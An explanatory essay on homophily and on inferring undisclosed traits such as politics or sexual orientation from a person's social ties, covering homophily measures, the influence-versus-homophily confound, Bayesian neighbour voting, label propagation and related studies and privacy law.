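# Homophily and guilt by association: inferring the traits of people who disclose nothing

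## Guessing a trait from the people around someone

Friends tend to resemble one another in age, schooling, politics and many other traits, a pattern sociologists call homophily. Someone who knows enough about a person's friends can therefore often guess things that the person never disclosed. Companies, governments and researchers now use computers to make such guesses about many people at once. The guesses range from accurate to badly wrong, and people disagree about who should be allowed to act on them.

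Ana is an invented user of an invented social platform. She opened an account with an email address and gave no other information, such as her age, town or politics. The platform can still identify ten of her friends, because they let its app read their phones' address books and her email address was in each one. Eight of these friends list party A on their profiles and two list party B, but Ana has never mentioned either. What can the platform infer about her party, and what may it do with that inference?

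If friends on this platform tend to share their politics, the platform can conclude that Ana is likelier to favour party A than she would be if her ten friends were evenly split. It can't conclude that she is 80% likely to favour it, because eight out of ten describes only her friends. Estimating a probability for Ana also requires knowing how strongly friends on the platform agree about politics and how popular party A is among all users. If nine in ten users list party A, eight of Ana's ten friends is no more than would be expected from ten random users, and the platform has learned little. If only one in ten lists it, eight is far more than chance would be likely to produce.

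What the platform may do with its guess is a separate question that depends a good deal on whether it is choosing an advertisement or compiling a list of suspects.

### People, ties and labels

In research, a social network is a set of people and a record of which pairs are connected. Each recorded connection is called a tie, and it might be a friendship on a platform, a follow, a phone call or an entry in a contact list. Whoever draws up the network decides what counts as a tie. On Facebook, for example, a tie could be a declared friendship, a private message, a wall post or a tag in a photograph (Bhagat, Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2011, *Node Classification in Social Networks*). Each choice produces a different network of the same people, and perhaps a different guess about Ana. Ties can run one way, as a subscription does, or both ways. They can also carry weights, such as the number of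 messages two people have exchanged, so that Ana's oldest friend counts for more than somebody she met once at a conference.

A trait is a fact about a person that someone is trying to guess, such as political leaning, age, sexual orientation or home city. If the platform has a value for the trait on file, that value is the person's label. Eight of Ana's friends are labelled "party A". Ana herself is unlabelled for both politics and home city. If she entered her home city, she would still be unlabelled for politics.

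In the notation of Bhagat and colleagues, *V* is the set of everyone in the network, *E* the set of ties and *W* their weights. Some members of *V* have labels, and the task is to use those labels and the ties to predict labels for the rest. Much ordinary prediction treats each case on its own. For example, a bank estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan might look at her income and debts without knowing who her friends are. In a network, the predictor can also use the labels of the people someone has ties to. For Ana, whose own entries are blank, those labels are nearly all the evidence there is. Once the predictor has assigned Ana a party, it can use that guess to predict the party of another silent user who has a tie to her, and repeat the process until the answers settle.

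Researchers usually test guesses about people who disclose nothing by hiding traits they already know and trying to recover them. Johan Ugander, a Stanford researcher, calls this "a fill-in-the-blanks problem" in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that friends of friends reveal hidden online traits*. He and his colleague Kristen Altenburger took friendship networks in which every person's traits were on record, erased the trait for some people, and tried to infer it from the remaining data. The method is sensible, but it measures success only on people whose traits the researchers already knew. People who chose not to disclose may differ from them, and this test can't show by how much.

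The labels can also be unreliable. Bhagat and colleagues point out that profiles go stale. Users omit or distort facts to protect their privacy, or forget to fill things in, and a few enjoy entering nonsense. Some datasets record only the positive form of a label, such as "smoker", and the analyst takes its absence to mean "non-smoker". If Ana's platform handled party A that way, it would take her silence to mean that she doesn't support the party, which is quite possibly false.

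### Three sources of information about Ana

Information about Ana can come from Ana, from people who know something about her, or from inferences based on facts about other people. People arguing about privacy often don't distinguish between these sources.

Ana's own disclosures include her purchases, clicks and posts as well as the forms she fills in, and an observer can use them to infer things she never stated. Stanford News gives the example of someone who buys diapers online and so probably has a baby. *GraphProfiler* (2026) takes this further by combining a person's scattered texts into a "personal knowledge graph", a map of the jobs, schools, places and relationships they mention, and inferring sensitive traits from the whole graph. Inferences like these still rely on data the person produced.

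Other people also reveal facts about Ana. A friend posts a photograph of her at a party A rally, or mentions her vote in a message. The ten friends who handed over their address books revealed only that they knew her. Contact lists also name people who never joined the service. *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* starts from this fact and studies what a platform could work out about non-users. A shadow profile is a file that a company assembles about someone from what others supply.

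Inferring Ana's politics from other people's is stranger, because her eight friends disclosed only their own. The platform has to assume that people with a tie between them probably share the trait. It can also make the inference from resemblance, without any tie. If Ana's choice of videos matches that of several thousand strangers who mostly list party A, the platform can guess that she favors party A too. Bhagat and colleagues describe networks of this sort, in which an analyst links two YouTube users because both have watched more than a certain number of the same videos. Inferences from ties and from resemblance are the ones that raise the hard questions about homophily and guilt by association.

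One reason to keep guessing from friends apart from the other methods is that it fails differently. If a friend wrongly reports that Ana supports party A, she can in principle ask for a correction. If the platform wrongly infers the same thing from the profiles of her eight friends, all of whom were honest about themselves, she has no false statement to dispute and no disclosure of her own to take back.

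In practice the sources mix, as in Ana's case, where her friends disclosed the ties and the platform inferred the politics. Hiding one's own friend list does little to prevent this. In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor study networks in which some users keep their profiles private while their friendships and group memberships stay visible, and they note that even a hidden friendship often shows up on the friend's public profile.

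Legal scholars have classified these cases differently, which can confuse readers. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) identify three reasons one person's privacy can depend on what other people do: social ties, similarities and differences. Their tie-based dependencies include the friend who passes information along. Natalie Ram notes in her 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that they also include the bystander whom a police body camera happens to record. The guess about Ana belongs under similarity, even though ties make it possible, because the platform imputes her friends' trait to her on the basis of "the company you keep".

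Dependencies that rest on difference also affect Ana. One of them is adverse inference, in which a person who withholds something looks suspect because most others disclose it. If nearly every user of the platform fills in the politics box, people may start to treat Ana's blank as information about her, so that she can't avoid disclosing something.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, uses yet another classification. The consultation version of its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) separates provided, observed and inferred data. Provided data include an age that a user types in. Observed data come from use of the service, such as likes or a phone's location. Inferred data are whatever a company derives from the other two, and the Board's example is a guess about someone's interests from "web browsing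 behaviour and/or network connections". A guess based on Ana's own browsing therefore falls into the same category as a guess based on her friends, although only the first relies on her own conduct.

### Keeping score

Five measures are common in this field. The following example covers four of them, and the fifth needs a separate example. Suppose the platform tests its predictor on 1,000 users whose party it already knows, with the labels hidden from the predictor. The predictor flags the users it predicts support party A.

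| | Supports party A | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 640 | 760 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the trait, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. It is the sensible estimate of the chance that Ana has the trait before anyone has looked at her friends. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 180 out of 240, or 75%. Recall is the share of people with the trait who were flagged, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. A flagged person such as Ana would care most about precision, while an organisation that wants to find every supporter would care most about recall.

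Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 guesses that were right, is 82%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 70% because it would be right about 700 people. To account for this, Zheleva and Getoor use a baseline that gives every private profile the most common label among the public ones. They call an attack on privacy successful only if its extra knowledge makes it significantly more accurate than this baseline. In their toy network of seven people, four show their trait, and two of those four share a value. The baseline assigns that value to all three private users and is wrong about every one of them.

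Most predictors give each person a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which a person is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more of the real supporters, which raises recall, but it usually also flags more of everybody else, which lowers precision. Google's machine-learning course advises choosing the cut-off according to how harmful each kind of error is. A campaign that sends Ana a leaflet by mistake has wasted a stamp, so it can use a low cut-off. An investigator deciding whom to question should set it much higher.

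The last measure, AUC, doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct flags against false alarms at every possible cut-off. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it, as Google's *Classification: ROC and AUC* also explains. Suppose two supporters of party A score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-supporters score 0.6 and 0.2. The supporter has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a supporter and a non-supporter, so the AUC is 0.75. Coin-flipping gets 0.5, and a predictor that ranks every supporter above every non-supporter gets 1. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, depends on the cut-off and the base rate. AUC depends on neither, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that three in four flagged people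 support party A.

### Who makes these guesses, and what they may do with them

Platforms make these guesses to sell advertising, and advertisers and data brokers (firms that collect personal data from many places and resell it) make them too. Lenders and insurers judge people by others who resemble them, and so do courts that use statistical risk scores for bail and sentencing. Intelligence services use people's ties to one another, and Ram cites the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records as an example. Researchers build and test the methods, sometimes with security uses in mind. Macskassy and Provost's *Classification in Networked Data* introduces its subject with linked web pages and papers that cite each other, and then with telephone accounts linked by calls and "possible terrorists" linked by communications.

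A case similar to Ana's has already reached Europe's highest court. From 2017 the Austrian postal company, Österreichische Post, collected information on the population's political affinities, using an algorithm that sorted addresses into target groups by socio-demographic criteria. It inferred that one man had a high affinity with a particular party, based on resemblance rather than on his friends. He had not consented, and although the company never passed the result to anyone else, he said it had left him upset and exposed, and he sued for €1,000. *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right to compensation* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023) reports the court's ruling on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. To be compensated for a breach, a claimant has to show damage and a causal link, but the damage need not reach any particular level of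 seriousness, and national courts set the amount.

According to BDK Advokati's *Austria: Probabilities as personal data*, a law firm's summary of an Austrian judgment, the court treated a person's supposed party affinity as sensitive data, like a political opinion, because one can infer the person's likely opinion from it. A company therefore needs the person's consent to process it. By that reasoning, Ana's platform would need her permission to store "probably party A" beside her email address, even if the guess were wrong.

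## Homophily: what it is, how it is measured and where it comes from

Any guess about Ana from her friends depends on the tendency of similar people to associate, which was noticed long before anyone kept records of friendships. Aristotle wrote that people love those who are like themselves, and Plato that similarity begets friendship, although each also suggested elsewhere that opposites might attract. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of the sociological research, defines homophily as the principle that contact occurs at a higher rate between similar people than between dissimilar ones. Because the definition concerns rates, it allows for many friendships between people who have little in common.

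Researchers in the 1920s and 1930s watched schoolchildren and found that the children made friends more often with others of similar background. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named this pattern homophily in 1954, in a study of friendship in two communities, Hilltown and Craftown. They distinguished two forms. Status homophily is based on similarity in social position, whether people are born into it (race, sex, age) or acquire it (religion, education, occupation). Value homophily is based on similarity in attitudes and beliefs.

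A shared preference for party A falls under value homophily, but McPherson and colleagues note that shared values often come from similar social positions. If party A does well among older churchgoers, then Ana's friends may agree about politics mainly because they are about the same age and attend the same church.

Homophily is much stronger for some traits than others. In the United States, McPherson and colleagues found it strongest for race and ethnicity, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. Much of their evidence comes from surveys that asked people with whom they "discuss important matters". Only 8% of adults who named at least two such confidants named anyone of another race, which is less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would have produced. In Detroit, 38% of men's close friends were within two years of their own age. Gender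 comes last partly because so many confidants are spouses and relatives. Overall, people's confidants were about 70% as mixed by sex as the general population.

Similarity also depends on the kind of tie. In one study that McPherson and colleagues review, 84% of men reported discussing politics only with other men, a much sharper split than among confidants in general. Some of this split is probably misreporting, since wives were far more likely to say they talked politics with their husbands than husbands were to say they did so with their wives. Similarity also tends to increase with the number of relationships two people share, so a colleague who is also a neighbour and a friend is better evidence of a person's traits than someone who is only a colleague.

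A similar pattern appears online. In *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016) collected profiles from the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo and calculated how often pairs of users matched. Two users who followed each other lived in the same region 53% of the time, compared with 38% when only one followed the other and 24% when neither did. For having attended the same university, the figures were 13.5%, 7.5% and 1.8%. Ana's ten ties are weak by this standard, because an entry in a phone's address book might be a close friend or a plumber.

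### Measuring it against chance

About half of the Weibo users lived in Beijing or Shanghai, so two strangers had a good chance of matching. This helps explain why the figure for unconnected users was as high as 24% in a country with more than thirty regions. McPherson and colleagues use "baseline homophily" for similarity that arises from the make-up of the population people can meet. They call any similarity beyond the baseline "inbreeding homophily".

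Suppose 60% of users on Ana's platform list party A, 40% list party B, and everyone has the same number of friends. The table covers 100 friendships, each counted twice, once for each friend.

| | Friend lists party A | Friend lists party B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lists party A | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| User lists party B | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

A group's homophily index is the share of its members' ties that stay inside the group. It is 84 out of 120, or 70%, for party A and 44 out of 80, or 55%, for party B. If people chose friends at random, 60% of their friends would support party A and 40% would support party B. The usual correction subtracts this baseline from the index and divides the result by the largest possible excess over the baseline. This gives (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25 for party A and (0.55 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.25 for party B. Relative to chance,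 the two groups are equally homophilous, and the gap between 70% and 55% comes entirely from party A's larger size.

Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) use an index on this scale for friendships in 84 American schools. The index is 0 when a group is at its baseline, 1 when its members have no outside friends, and negative when they have more outside friends than expected by chance.

The correction matters most for small groups. McPherson and colleagues report that about 80% of Jewish marriages in the United States were to other Jews, who made up less than 2% of the population. With a baseline of 2%, the corrected index is 0.80, so group size explains almost none of the pattern. American Protestants also tend to marry each other, but they are so numerous that random pairing would produce many such marriages anyway, and their inbreeding homophily is the lowest of any religious group in the review.

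My example assumed that everybody has the same number of friends. In *An Economic Model of Friendship* (2007), Currarini, Jackson and Pin try to explain, among other things, why larger groups form more ties per person. When they do, a large group has a bigger share of the ties than of the population, and an analyst has to decide which share to treat as the level expected by chance.

The homophily index describes one group. For a whole network, the common measure is the assortativity coefficient, written *r*, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines as

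*r* = (Σ *e*ᵢᵢ − Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) / (1 − Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that join two members of group *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share with a member of group *i* at one end, and *b*ᵢ is the share with a member of group *i* at the other. Σ means "add up over all the groups". The top line is the share of ties joining like with like, minus the share that chance would produce, and the bottom line is the largest value the top line could take. Newman's baseline uses shares of ties, so it accounts for unequal numbers of friends.

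On Ana's platform, 64% of friendships join supporters of the same party (42% within A and 22% within B). Chance would give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. So *r* is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25, the same figure as before, as it must be when there are two groups and everyone has equally many friends. An *r* of 0.25 gives a modest amount of information about any one person. A random user has a 60% chance of listing party A. If the platform learns that one of her friends, chosen at random, lists party A, the chance rises to 70%. If that friend lists party B, it falls to 45%.

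Real values can be much higher. Newman calculates *r* for race among heterosexual couples in a 1992 San Francisco study that sorted people into four groups. About 74% of the partnerships were within a group, compared with about 31% expected by chance, which gives an *r* of 0.62. A value of 0 means ties are unrelated to the trait, and 1 means every tie joins people who share it. Negative values mean people tend to connect with those unlike themselves, but *r* often can't get near −1, because with several groups even random mixing mostly pairs people from different groups. For a trait on a numerical scale, Newman uses the ordinary correlation between the values at the two ends of each tie. Among 1,141 married American couples, the correlation between the spouses' ages at marriage was 0.574.

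A single figure for a network is an average, and it can hide variation within the network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates this with five small artificial networks that each have 40 members, 160 ties and an *r* of exactly 0, but very different mixing around individual members. Many real networks turned out to be similarly uneven. An *r* of 0.25 on Ana's platform might therefore combine towns where friends nearly always vote alike with towns where friendship and voting are unrelated, and it would help the platform to know which kind she lives in. People also differ in how much they favour friends with a given trait (monophily), so ties can help predict even traits such as gender, for which average homophily is weak.

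Separating the baseline from the excess also helps to interpret changes over time. Smith, McPherson and Smith-Lovin (2014), in *Social networks are more demographically diverse than in the past*, compared the confidants that Americans named in the General Social Survey in 1985 and 2004. The traits ranked in almost the same order in both years, with race dividing people most and education and sex least. Fewer than 10% of ties between confidants crossed racial lines, while more than 40% joined a man and a woman.

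More people had a confidant of another race or religion in 2004 than in 1985, but Smith and colleagues found little change once they adjusted for the country's growing diversity. Ties between men and women also became more common, and because the ratio of men to women hardly altered, this was a fall in homophily beyond the baseline. Smith and colleagues attribute it to men's and women's increasingly similar working and family lives. They also expected friendships to become more divided by education, because income gaps between more and less educated people had widened a great deal. Mostly this didn't happen, although people with a high-school education or less became rather more cut off from everyone else.

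### How friends come to be alike

These measures show that friends are alike, but not why. Suppose Ana does support party A, like eight of her friends. She might have sought out people who shared her politics (choice), or she might live in a town where nearly everyone she could have befriended supports party A (limited opportunity). Her friends might have persuaded her, or she them (influence). Or the same events, such as the closure of the town's only factory under a party B government, might have pushed them all toward party A (shared surroundings).

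Inbreeding homophily reflects more than personal choice. McPherson and colleagues warn that it also includes sorting by schools, workplaces and clubs, and similarity on one trait that comes with similarity on another. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, give the example of high-school teachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. If both choose friends among their colleagues without regard to gender, most of their friends will still be of the majority sex in their workplace.

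Kossinets and Watts tried to measure how much homophily comes from choice by observing ties as they formed. They combined one academic year of email logs from 30,396 students, staff and faculty at a large American university with anonymised records of their attributes and courses. Two people had a tie on a given day if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. Each pair got a similarity score from 0 to 6, with one point for each match on gender, age, status at the university, academic field, year, and whether they came from the United States. On an average day, a pair scoring 6 was about 50 times more likely to form a new tie than a pair scoring 0.

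This apparently very strong preference for similar people almost vanished when Kossinets and Watts compared only pairs who already shared a group, which they inferred from how many mass emails both had received. Each extra point of similarity then raised the odds of a tie by only about 3%. Among pairs with a friend in common, the 50-fold gap shrank to about fourfold. Most new ties formed in these two situations. Around 60% joined people who already had a friend in common, and 30% joined people who shared a group (some did both). Similarity mattered a great deal among people far apart in the network, but they seldom formed ties.

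Opportunity itself depends partly on choice, because people have some say over which groups they join. Among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, the most similar were about 300 times as likely as the least similar to share one by the spring. A student picks a course partly out of interest and partly because her earlier choices left it open to her. There she meets people like herself and, through them, their friends, who also tend to be like her.

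Kossinets and Watts suggest that a fairly weak preference could grow in this way, over many rounds, into the strong homophily that researchers observe. They call this speculation and say that testing it would require simulations, which they did not run. Their data also lacked race and income, and people may choose their associates more deliberately on those traits.

Work on race also points to both causes. In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (2009), Currarini, Jackson and Pin fitted a model of friendship to American school data to separate students' preferences from their chances of meeting. Students preferred friends of their own race and also met them more often than the school's racial make-up would predict.

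### Why influence is hard to detect

Kossinets and Watts could leave influence aside because a person's age doesn't change to match a friend's. Friends can, however, influence each other's politics and, among teenagers, behaviour. Researchers long took the resemblance between delinquents and their friends as proof of peer pressure. According to McPherson and colleagues, researchers moved rather decisively away from this interpretation after studies that followed the same teenagers over time became available in the 1970s.

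Following people over time does not always show whether friends influence each other or are just alike. Suppose Ana's friends switch to party A and she switches later. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show why this need not mean that they influenced her. Some unrecorded trait, perhaps distrust of officials, may affect both whom people befriend and when they switch party. A friend's early switch is then evidence that the friend has the trait and, because the two are friends, that Ana has it too. If she does, she will probably switch as well. Her friends' past behaviour therefore predicts her future behaviour even if they have never discussed politics.

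Taking account of Ana's past behaviour does not remove the problem, and neither does taking account of her recorded traits, unless these capture everything relevant about the hidden one. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful 2009 study by Aral and colleagues, which matched instant-messaging users on 46 characteristics before attributing any of an online service's spread to influence. Any other characteristic that affected both friendship and adoption would still have looked like influence. The sensible reading is that influence and homophily can't be told apart from observation alone, unless the researcher has good reason to rule out hidden traits or is willing to make strong assumptions about the process.

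A cleverer test for influence uses friendships that only one person reports. Christakis and Fowler, who argued in 2007 that obesity spreads between friends, reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause such as a new fast-food restaurant would affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody and a hidden trait governed both friendship and the outcome. The asymmetry expected from influence still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

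Shared surroundings cause a similar difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats them and homophily as nearly ubiquitous in social networks. In one of its examples, two college students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries then change their weight. Anyone who saw only the friendship and the weights might conclude that one student had affected the other's weight.

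Influence can also produce false conclusions about individuals. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, each person has a fixed trait that friends tend to share and tosses a coin to make an initial choice. After that, people copy the choice of a randomly picked friend, with occasional exceptions. The trait has no effect on the choice, yet after a few hundred steps the two are clearly associated, because copying makes clusters of friends agree and the clusters differ in the trait. In one run the association later reversed. A pollster who surveyed such a population might report that older voters are drawn to party A. In fact, they had only been copying one another and might as easily have settled on party B.

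This problem can be partly overcome. Experiments avoid it, but researchers can rarely assign people friends or opinions. Shalizi and Thomas suggest looking for upper and lower limits on the size of influence, or using the communities visible in a network as a stand-in for the hidden trait. Research has continued since then. Shalizi's online bibliography, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, lists a 2023 paper he wrote with Edward McFowland that estimates influence by inferring people's hidden positions.

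### When the cause matters

To guess Ana's party, the platform mostly doesn't need to know why friends agree. Whether the cause is choice, limited opportunity, influence or shared surroundings, her friends' labels are evidence about hers, and the platform can measure how good that evidence is on users whose party it knows. The cause matters for prediction when conditions change. For instance, if friends agree because they live in the same places, a measurement from a period when few users moved house may be a poor guide once many do. The cause also matters to anyone who wants to change Ana's vote. Persuading her friends to leave party A would tend to change it if they influence her, but not if they are alike only because they grew up in the same town.

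Someone who wants to judge Ana, rather than predict her vote, can't ignore the cause, because praise and blame depend on what a person did. If she picked her friends for their politics, her ties reflect her own decision. If almost everyone she grew up with supports party A, the same eight labels reflect where she grew up. If she met these friends through a choir, she chose them for their singing. Anybody who holds the eight labels against her is assuming that she chose her friends for their politics. Shalizi and Thomas's argument implies that records of friendships and behaviour usually can't support that assumption without other knowledge, such as how she met them.

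Ana is still in touch with her eight friends, but this is weak evidence that she agrees with them, because people seem to keep the friends they keep running into. Kossinets and Watts found that the least similar pairs were only about 1.2 times as likely as the most similar to lose touch on a given day, and the difference almost disappeared among pairs who shared a group. Their data did not cover politics, and people may well fall out over politics more readily than over age or academic field.

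## Inferring a trait from friends, and from friends of friends

Ana's platform knows the parties of her ten friends, and it can measure how often friends agree about politics. From these two facts, it can estimate the probability that Ana belongs to a given party using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1.

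### Counting friends as votes

Suppose the two parties are equally popular, so the odds that Ana favours party A start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that 70% of any user's friends share that user's party. If Ana favours party A, each friend of hers lists party A with probability 0.7. If she favours party B, the probability is 0.3. A friend who lists party A is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if Ana favours A, and under Bayes' rule the platform multiplies her odds by that ratio. A friend who lists party B multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which exactly cancels one friend for A. With eight friends for A and two for B, six votes remain:

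odds for party A = (0.7/0.3)⁸ × (0.3/0.7)² = (0.7/0.3)⁶ ≈ 161

Odds of 161 to 1 are a probability of about 99%.

The answer depends on how often friends agree. If friends share a party only 55% of the time, the same ten friends give odds of (0.55/0.45)⁶, about 3.3 to 1, that Ana favours party A, a probability of 77%. At 50%, her friends' parties give no information about hers. At 30%, on a platform where people mostly befriend their opponents, eight of ten friends favouring party A would be strong evidence that Ana favours party B.

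Many predictors skip this calculation and use the share of friends with each label, which for Ana is 80% for party A. This is the simplest form of the neighbour vote. It picks the same party as Bayes' rule when the parties are equally popular and friends tend to agree. But 80% is much too low as a probability if friends agree 70% of the time, and slightly too high if they agree 55% of the time.

The same method works when the parties differ in size. On the platform tabulated earlier, 60% of users list party A, so the starting odds that Ana supports A are 1.5 to 1. Supporters of A have 70% of their friends in party A, and supporters of B have 45%. Each friend in A multiplies Ana's odds by 0.70/0.45 and each friend in B multiplies them by 0.30/0.55, which gives a probability of about 94% that she supports A.

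This calculation comes from *Inferring Privacy Information From Social Networks* (He, Chu and Liu, 2006), which assumes that, given Ana's party, her friends' labels are independent of one another. That is rarely true. If all ten friends sing in the same choir and have argued about politics for years, they may agree because they have influenced one another, whatever Ana thinks. If the ten are worth only as much as a lead of two independent votes for party A, the odds fall from (0.7/0.3)⁶ to (0.7/0.3)², and the probability falls from 99% to about 84%. The platform can't tell from the count alone how many independent votes ten friends are worth, but it can check whether 99% of the users it gives a 99% chance of supporting party A actually do.

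### Rare traits

The figures 0.7 and 0.3 are consistent only because the two parties are the same size. Every tie between a supporter of A and a supporter of B belongs to both groups, so counting these ties from either group must give the same number. He and colleagues use this fact to derive the cross-group probability from the base rate and the within-group probability.

Suppose 5% of users have a trait, everyone has the same number of friends, and 30% of the friends of people with the trait also have it. The other 70% of their friendships are with people without the trait, who outnumber them 19 to 1, so those friendships make up only 0.7/19, or 3.7%, of the friendships of people without the trait. A friend with the trait therefore multiplies the odds that a user has it by 0.3/0.037, or about 8, and a friend without it multiplies them by 0.7/0.963, or about 0.73.

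If the prior odds are 1 to 19, a user with ten friends, three of whom have the trait, has about a 75% chance of having it too. The probability falls to 21% with two such friends and to about 2% with one. The last figure is below the 5% base rate because someone with the trait would typically have three such friends. A platform that predicted the trait only when a majority of a user's friends had it would predict that none of these users had it.

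### Testing the calculation with an invented trait

He and colleagues tested their method on 66,766 profiles from LiveJournal, a blogging site, with about four million ties between them. The ties were real, but a program assigned an invented trait by following them, with a set probability, called the influence strength, that a friend of somebody with the trait would have it too. When 30% of users had the trait, guessing that nobody did was right 70% of the time. Using friends' traits raised this to 95% at an influence strength of 0.9, but did not improve accuracy at a strength of 0.3, the same as the base rate.

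Hiding labels made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. At an influence strength of 0.7, accuracy fell from 84.6% when 90% of users showed their labels to 81.5% when only 10% did. Many users had more than ten friends, so a few visible labels usually remained. When a friend's label was hidden, the method searched that friend's own friends, and further out if necessary, until it found a visible label.

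The experiment favors the predictor, because the program that assigned the trait followed almost the same rule as the program that guessed it. It shows what friends can reveal when a trait does pass along ties in this way, but it is a poor guide to how well friends predict real politics.

### Passing labels along ties

Label propagation applies the idea of looking past friends who disclose nothing to a whole network at once. Each user has a score for each party. The scores of labelled users stay fixed. In every round, each unlabelled user's score becomes the average of her friends' scores from the round before. This repeats until the scores stop changing.

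Suppose Ana had only two friends, Carla, who lists party A, and Ben, who lists nothing. Ben's friends are Ana and two supporters of party B. Ana and Ben both start at 50% for party A. After one round, Ana is at 75%, the average of Carla's 100% and Ben's 50%, and Ben is at 17%. After the second round, Ana is at 58% and Ben at 25%. The scores settle at 60% for Ana and 20% for Ben. The two supporters of party B have lowered Ana's score, though she may never have met them.

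Gayo-Avello (2010), in *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us*, ran a version of this on 1.8 million Twitter users, treating the accounts each user followed as that user's neighbours. Gayo-Avello labelled users by words in their biographies, such as "democrat" or "gop", and held back a fifth of the labelled users for testing. This gave 248 Democrats and 2,040 Republicans in total, about one user in 800.

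When one label is much more common than the other, simple averaging tends to assign it to nearly everyone. Gayo-Avello tried several corrections. One compares each user's party scores with those of an imaginary user connected to everyone in the network, then picks the party for which the real user's score exceeds the imaginary user's by the largest percentage.

The best version correctly classified about 95% of the test users to whom it assigned a party. Gayo-Avello compares this with 81% for guessing at random in proportion to each party's share of the labels, but calling everyone a Republican would have been right 89% of the time. The program assigned no party to about one test user in nine, and about 30% of the users it called Democrats were Republicans. For sex, it was right about 66% of the time and left more than a third of the test users unclassified.

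The program's score for sexual orientation, 100% correct among the users it classified, is close to meaningless. Gayo-Avello found 1,471 users whose biographies contained words such as "gay" or "lgbt" and only 15 who described themselves as heterosexual, presumably because few straight people mention their orientation. The program never identified a heterosexual test user, and labeling everyone gay would have been correct about 99% of the time.

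Everyone in these tests had announced the trait in a biography, and people who announce their politics probably follow others who do the same. A silent user such as Ana may follow a much more mixed set of accounts.

### Which traits friends give away

Friendships predict some traits well and others hardly at all. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, collected the Facebook friendships of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University in Texas. They took each student's major, year of entry and residential college from the university's directories, so these labels didn't depend on what students chose to post.

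Their method treats people who share a trait as a community with many ties inside it and few leading out. It starts from some known members. At each step it adds the user who most increases the share of the group's ties that stay inside the group, corrected for chance, and it stops when no addition would increase that share. Given 20% of a residential college's members, the method found over 80% of the rest, and more than 95% of the people it picked were members. It failed for majors, as did three other methods. Rice undergraduates take courses in many departments and often choose a major late, so friendships don't form around majors.

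Rice assigns undergraduates to residential colleges at random. Students live and eat in their college and make friends with others there, so their friendships reveal their college even though none of them joined it to be with similar people.

Mislove and colleagues also collected 63,731 profiles from Facebook's New Orleans network and compared how often friends shared a trait with how often they would by chance. Friends had attended the same high school 53 times as often as would be expected by chance, partly because two random people seldom share a high school. The ratio was 2.9 for home town and only 1.9 for political views.

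A person's friends can also reveal a rare and sensitive trait. In 2009 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed 4,080 profiles from the university's Facebook network for a class project they called "Gaydar". According to FlowingData, gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. The students used the percentage of each user's friends who identified as gay men as the input to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

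They could not verify all of the predictions and relied on what they knew about classmates who hadn't disclosed their orientation, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook*. Metro Weekly's *Outings via Facebook* reported that the method didn't work for lesbians or for bisexual men and women. Because gay men are a small minority, the sevenfold difference doesn't show how many of the men flagged by such a program would actually be gay.

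### Adding what people do

Information from friends can also supplement what a person posts. In *Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference* (2012), Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths predicted the gender, age and political affiliation of Twitter users from their own accounts, then added information from their friends' profiles and posts. Accuracy rose significantly for age and politics, two traits on which friends tend to be alike. Here too, the users had volunteered their politics. The political data, as described in *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications*, covered 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats who had classified themselves in WeFollow, a directory of Twitter users.

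Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined the friendships of 1.1 million users of the social network Google+ with the apps, books, films and other items those users had reviewed in Google's online store. Their program gives the target user a stock of votes. In each round, everyone who holds votes passes them on in equal thirds to friends, to people who reviewed the same items and to people known to share a trait. A tenth of all votes returns to the target each round, which keeps the votes close to her. Once the distribution settles, each user divides her votes among the traits on her own profile, and the program assigns the target the trait with the most votes.

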